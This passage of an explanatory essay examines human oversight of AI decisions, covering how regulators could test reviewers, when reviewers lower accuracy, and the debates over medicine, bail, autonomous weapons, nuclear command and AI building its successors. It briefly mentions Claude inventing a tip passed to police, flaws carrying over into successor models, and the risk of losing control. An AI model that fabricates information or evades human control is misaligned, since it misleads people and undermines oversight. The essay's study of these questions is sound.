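Technical standards could make "effectively" more precise. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026 and was planned to be finished at the end of the year. But the standards may not set minimum scores. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but doesn't set a required level.

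Time per decision is easy to measure, and it can prove that a review was nominal. If a recruiter approves 900 rejections in an hour, she has spent an average of four seconds on each. A long time proves little, since she may have left the window open while she was away from her desk.

Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose 45 of the 900 rejected applicants were qualified. A good reviewer might reinstate 36 of those 45, while a careless one who reinstated 36 rejected applicants at random would pick only about two qualified people. Both would have overruled the agent in 4% of cases, so a regulator that only required a minimum override rate could not tell them apart. The regulator would also have to check whether the overrides were justified and whether managers let them stand.

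The regulator can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It could add 50 fictitious applications from clearly qualified people to the rejected pile. If reviewers reversed 40 of those rejections, their catch rate for such cases would be between about 66% and 90%, at 95% confidence. The regulator should choose the cases and the timing itself, because a company that plants its own errors can make them obvious or warn its staff.

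To address the problem in the SCHUFA ruling, the regulator could run a similar test by giving recruiters fictitious applications with a randomly chosen high or low ranking. If the same application usually succeeds with a high ranking and fails with a low one, the recruiters are drawing strongly on the agent. This is better evidence than how often recruiters agree with the agent, because it shows what they would have done if the agent had ranked the person differently.

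None of these tests measures how many real applicants are still wrongly rejected. To estimate that, an independent recruiter could reread a random sample of final rejections without seeing the ranking. If she found three mistakes in 300, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 2.9%. Recruiters also disagree about who is qualified, so two of them should read each sampled application.

A large employer can afford these checks, but one that hires five people a year would never collect enough cases. It would make more sense to require the provider to run the tests with many customers' reviewers and include the results in the documents it already has to prepare. The regulator could then repeat a few of the tests without warning. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such tests, but a provider that has never measured whether reviewers catch its system's mistakes will struggle to show that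 people can oversee the system effectively.

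## Should some decisions stay with people however good the agent is?

Human reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes, but they can also add mistakes, because they sometimes overrule the system when it is right. As systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and are more likely to be reviewing an answer that was already correct. Some researchers conclude that people should leave certain decisions to AI altogether. Others want people to keep some decisions even if the decisions are less accurate as a result.

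### When a reviewer makes results worse

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong answers but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. She fixes four mistakes and adds 4.5, so the results are slightly worse with her than without her. If the system improves to 99% and her habits stay the same, she fixes 0.4 mistakes and adds almost five. If a is the system's accuracy, she helps only when

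share of errors she corrects ÷ share of right answers she spoils > a/(1 − a)

To avoid lowering overall accuracy, a person reviewing an agent's answers has to be at least nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one if the agent is 90% accurate, and at least 99 times as likely if it is 99% accurate.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which suits diagnosis better than payments. If a fraudulent change of bank details costs €40,000 and a needless delay costs €20, Jonas can make 2,000 false stops for every fraud he catches and still break even. The accuracy argument is therefore weak when a reviewer can only block an action and a needless block does little harm. It is much stronger when she must choose between two answers and either mistake could hurt someone.

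*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was the stronger of the two, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When the person was stronger, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone.

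In one of these experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

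Those experiments mostly used simple classifiers, so they are now dated. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The 0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons and shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. It is probably also a little too large, because whichever side scores higher in a small experiment has usually had some luck. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

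### Which tasks need a person?

Medicine has some of the clearest cases of AI doing better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a better arrangement with 70 doctors, in which the doctor and the AI each analysed a case and the AI then compared their views. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. The new arrangement nearly closed the gap between doctors and the AI, but the trial didn't show that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone.

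The AI's opinion also wasn't independent of the doctors'. When doctors went first, the AI's analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but the radiologists did no better on average when they had its help. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that the AI read the scans it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

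People add more when they can question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%, but people who could talk with GPT-4o did better than both. People also gained 16 percentage points from working with a model that scored only 39% alone. In a second set of experiments, people who received advice but couldn't discuss it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. An approval request is closer to one-way advice than to a conversation, so these results are a reason to let reviewers ask the agent questions.

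People can also contribute by choosing between AI systems or directing them. In the quiz study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone got little more than a third of the answers right, but teams of people and AIs got 81.7% right, more than the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, so people contributed mostly by choosing between the two. In the data-science competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), the strongest entrants gave agents the routine work and made the strategic decisions themselves.

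In some tasks, AI isn't better than people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial of a risk score for bail hearings in Wisconsin. The score alone classified defendants worse than the judge did, and seeing it didn't make the judge more accurate. A language model also did worse than the judge. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

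Using AI alone seems best for self-contained questions with checkable answers, once the AI clearly outperforms people. People add the most when they have information the system lacks, can discuss the answer, or do a separate part of the work.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied the accuracy argument to medical care in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, and argue that doctors who supervise it will probably make its results worse. They point to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But a chess computer can see the whole board, whereas a medical AI may miss an important symptom because the patient didn't mention it. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most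 of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

There is also little evidence on how well doctors and AI work together. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Doctors with AI didn't always do better than AI alone, but the results were too uncertain to support a general rule.

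### Someone has to answer

An AI system can't lose a medical licence or pay compensation, so somebody else has to answer for the harm it does. Epocrates points out that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. Putting a doctor's name on every decision isn't enough by itself, because a doctor who signs without opening the file can't explain the decision to the patient.

Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent's terms is answerable, and they distinguish people who actually have that role from people who have it only on paper. A hospital director who chose the system, set its limits and studies its results could answer for a diagnosis that no doctor reviewed. The argument from answerability therefore requires a person with real control over how the hospital uses the system, but that person doesn't have to make each decision, and neither does anyone else.

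Emanuel and two colleagues have proposed licensing autonomous medical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A licence would let a regulator withdraw a bad system, but an injured patient would still need someone to explain the decision and compensate her.

### Are people owed a human judgement?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave a different reason in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want "to be treated by an LLM". His question could be a prediction about safety, which a trial could test, or a claim that sick people should have a person looking after them even if the machine is more accurate.

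The second claim seems stronger for court decisions than for medical diagnosis. Most patients mainly want to know what is wrong with them, and a patient who prefers the more accurate system should arguably be free to choose it. A defendant also has an interest in being heard by someone who can understand what losing her liberty would mean and who can show mercy. A proper appeal to a person may be enough if what matters is being heard, but if only a person has the right to punish another, no improvement in AI would justify letting it pass sentence.

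Having a person decide in name only satisfies neither version. Cigna's patients reportedly got a doctor's signature without any human judgement. A system that read each patient's whole file would at least have considered more of their circumstances.

Some decisions that look like predictions also contain a value judgement. In the Wisconsin trial, judges decided 943 cases without seeing the score. In 195 of them, the score recommended cash bail and the judge required no payment. The reverse happened in 89. Whether the score or the judge was too harsh depends partly on how bad it is to demand money from someone who would have returned to court anyway. A prediction can't settle that, though lawmakers could settle it in advance for all defendants.

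### Mistakes made everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with an unusual form of a disease, and each doctor has a 10% chance of missing it. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 100 patients get the wrong diagnosis, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If all the clinics use one AI system with a 10% chance of not recognising this form, either nobody gets the wrong diagnosis or all 1,000 do. The average number of wrong diagnoses is the same, but if the AI system misses the disease, no clinic gets a different result that might alert the others.

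Having doctors approve the diagnoses helps little if they defer to the system. If the doctors followed a wrong diagnosis as often as the professional analysts followed their agent (86% of the time), 860 of the 1,000 patients would still receive it.

Shared mistakes are faster to correct, because a developer can fix one system everywhere in a day, while retraining 1,000 doctors takes years. But someone has to find the mistake first. Clinics could keep some judgements independent, without a person approving every case, by introducing updates gradually, using different systems, or having doctors diagnose a random share of patients without AI.

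### Keeping the ability to take over

People who stop making decisions lose the skill to make them, as the colonoscopy study suggested. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with agents may never acquire the skill. A hospital might then be unable to switch off a faulty system because nobody could do its work.

Approving an agent's answers is poor practice for working without it, so a nominal reviewer doesn't solve this problem either. Doctors could stay in practice by diagnosing some patients themselves, but if the AI is better, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the AI gets 5% of diagnoses wrong and doctors get 10% wrong. If a hospital sees 10,000 patients a year and doctors diagnose 1,000 of them alone, about 50 more patients a year will get the wrong diagnosis. Doctors could instead practise on old cases with the AI's answer hidden. That takes time but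 harms nobody, so it seems the better choice wherever old cases are realistic enough.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would rule out such agents however accurate they are. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, but developers still decide which functions it can use. At the fifth, which is full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code, so nobody has listed everything it can do.

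They examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and fairness. Greater autonomy makes an agent more helpful, but it also increases risks to privacy, security and safety, because the agent can do more that its developers didn't foresee. They found "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, and prefer agents that leave people some control. They say people should also keep some control over a general intelligence, which others hope could help with climate change or hunger if it were fully autonomous.

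How much this would forbid depends on how full autonomy is defined. Mitchell and colleagues' list of levels puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. But they define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", which leaves out an agent confined to a sandbox. The case is persuasive on this narrower definition. The invoice agent could work all month without asking for approval as long as it couldn't raise its own €5,000 limit at the bank, and the company would gain little by letting it raise that limit. The paper reviews products and arguments and doesn't measure harm, so it can't show how much riskier each level is than the one below.

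### Delay and competition

Keeping a person in charge can also hurt people. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. If a doctor had to approve every adjustment, patients might lose much of that gain. For someone who can't get an appointment, the choice may be between AI alone and no care.

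Suppose that review prevents one serious injury per 10,000 patients and that waiting for it causes three. Keeping the review then causes two more injuries than dropping it would, although nobody will blame the reviewer for them. This argument applies only to review that delays treatment. A doctor can check a sample of insulin doses the next day without making anyone wait.

Companies may also drop review for reasons unrelated to patients or customers. If reviewing a payment costs $2, a company with 12,000 payments a year saves $24,000 by stopping. Its competitors then have a reason to stop too, especially if suppliers bear most of the losses from errors. Each company might prefer to keep its reviewers if the others did, so a rule that binds all of them can keep review in place when a single company's promise can't.

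People on both sides of the medical debate have something to gain. One of Emanuel's co-authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association represents doctors, whose work is at stake. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but large trials run by people with no stake in the result would be good to have.

### The use of force

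The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive makes exceptions for some defences against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could mean losing a ship and its crew.

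The word "appropriate" lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defence and a drone that searches a city for fighters, and it sets no minimum. Requiring a person to approve each target would be stricter but not necessarily better, since an operator could comply after looking at a blurred image for a few seconds.

Governments have discussed limits on these weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of experts had to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its task was to settle elements of a possible agreement, so even if it succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate a treaty. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result that most want. In December 2024, by comparison, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three voted against.

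Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban those that target people, partly for ethical reasons that would still apply if the weapons became more accurate. Opponents can reply that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The objection is serious, but it needs evidence from real fighting, and armies have little reason to publish their mistakes.

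There is more agreement about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also doesn't mention the warning systems a president would rely on. A person could formally make the decision after an AI system had determined what she believed about an attack.

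Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A program could have made the same comparison, so the example supports checking independent evidence as much as relying on human judgement.

A better reason to keep people in charge is that nobody can establish how accurate an AI system would be at this decision. Suppose a real attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and a warning system raises one false alarm a decade. Even if the system never misses an attack, about 99% of its alarms will be false. No country can collect thousands of real cases to test whether an AI system would recognise the other 1%, and a single mistake could kill millions.

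### AI that builds AI

AI developers face a similar lack of evidence when they use a model to build its successor. A flaw in the first model could carry over to the successor and to the tests the first model helps write. If researchers come to depend on AI to understand the work, they may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it. He proposes legislation for the most advanced developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

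A developer that would otherwise produce four much stronger models a year would produce between 2 and 2.4 under the rule, if it did no other work during the wait. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how the evaluators use the time. A 90-day wait is only slightly longer than the 81 days that passed before anyone told the Philadelphia police about Claude's invented tip. The inside evaluators and the power to block training therefore seem more important than the wait, because they give people information and a way to act on it.

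Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit also needs a test of the safeguards, which gets harder to design as AI surpasses the test's designers.

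On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Unless it is spelled out, "control" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the US directive. An agreement would need to specify who can stop a training run, on what evidence and how quickly.

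Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This concern is reasonable because a large company can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new competitor can. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which makes it less likely that the idea benefits Anthropic alone, but they all run established companies, so their support doesn't address the concern about newcomers. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the duties only to the most capable models and publicly funding the testing.

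### Facts and values

These disputes mix questions that evidence could settle with questions that it couldn't.

| Decision | Evidence could show | Evidence could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a disease | Whether doctors improve on the AI's answers | How many extra errors are acceptable to keep doctors in practice |
| Setting bail | Who better predicts whether defendants return to court | How much liberty to give up to prevent one missed hearing |
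| Attacking a target | Whether a weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would | Whether a machine may choose a person to kill |
| Training a stronger AI | Whether evaluators can find planted flaws in the time allowed | How long to delay new medicines for a lower risk of losing control |

Asking what evidence would change someone's mind can show whether her objection rests on facts or values. A doctor who opposes autonomous AI because it misses too much should accept it if a large trial with real patients shows that it does better alone, but one who thinks patients are owed a person's attention can accept the same trial and still object. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control is also about values, while their choice of perplexity as a measure is a factual judgment that could prove wrong.

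AI developers know more than most people about what their systems can do, so their evidence on factual questions should carry weight, but it should also be checked independently. They have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear for faster progress, and that decision belongs with the public and its representatives.
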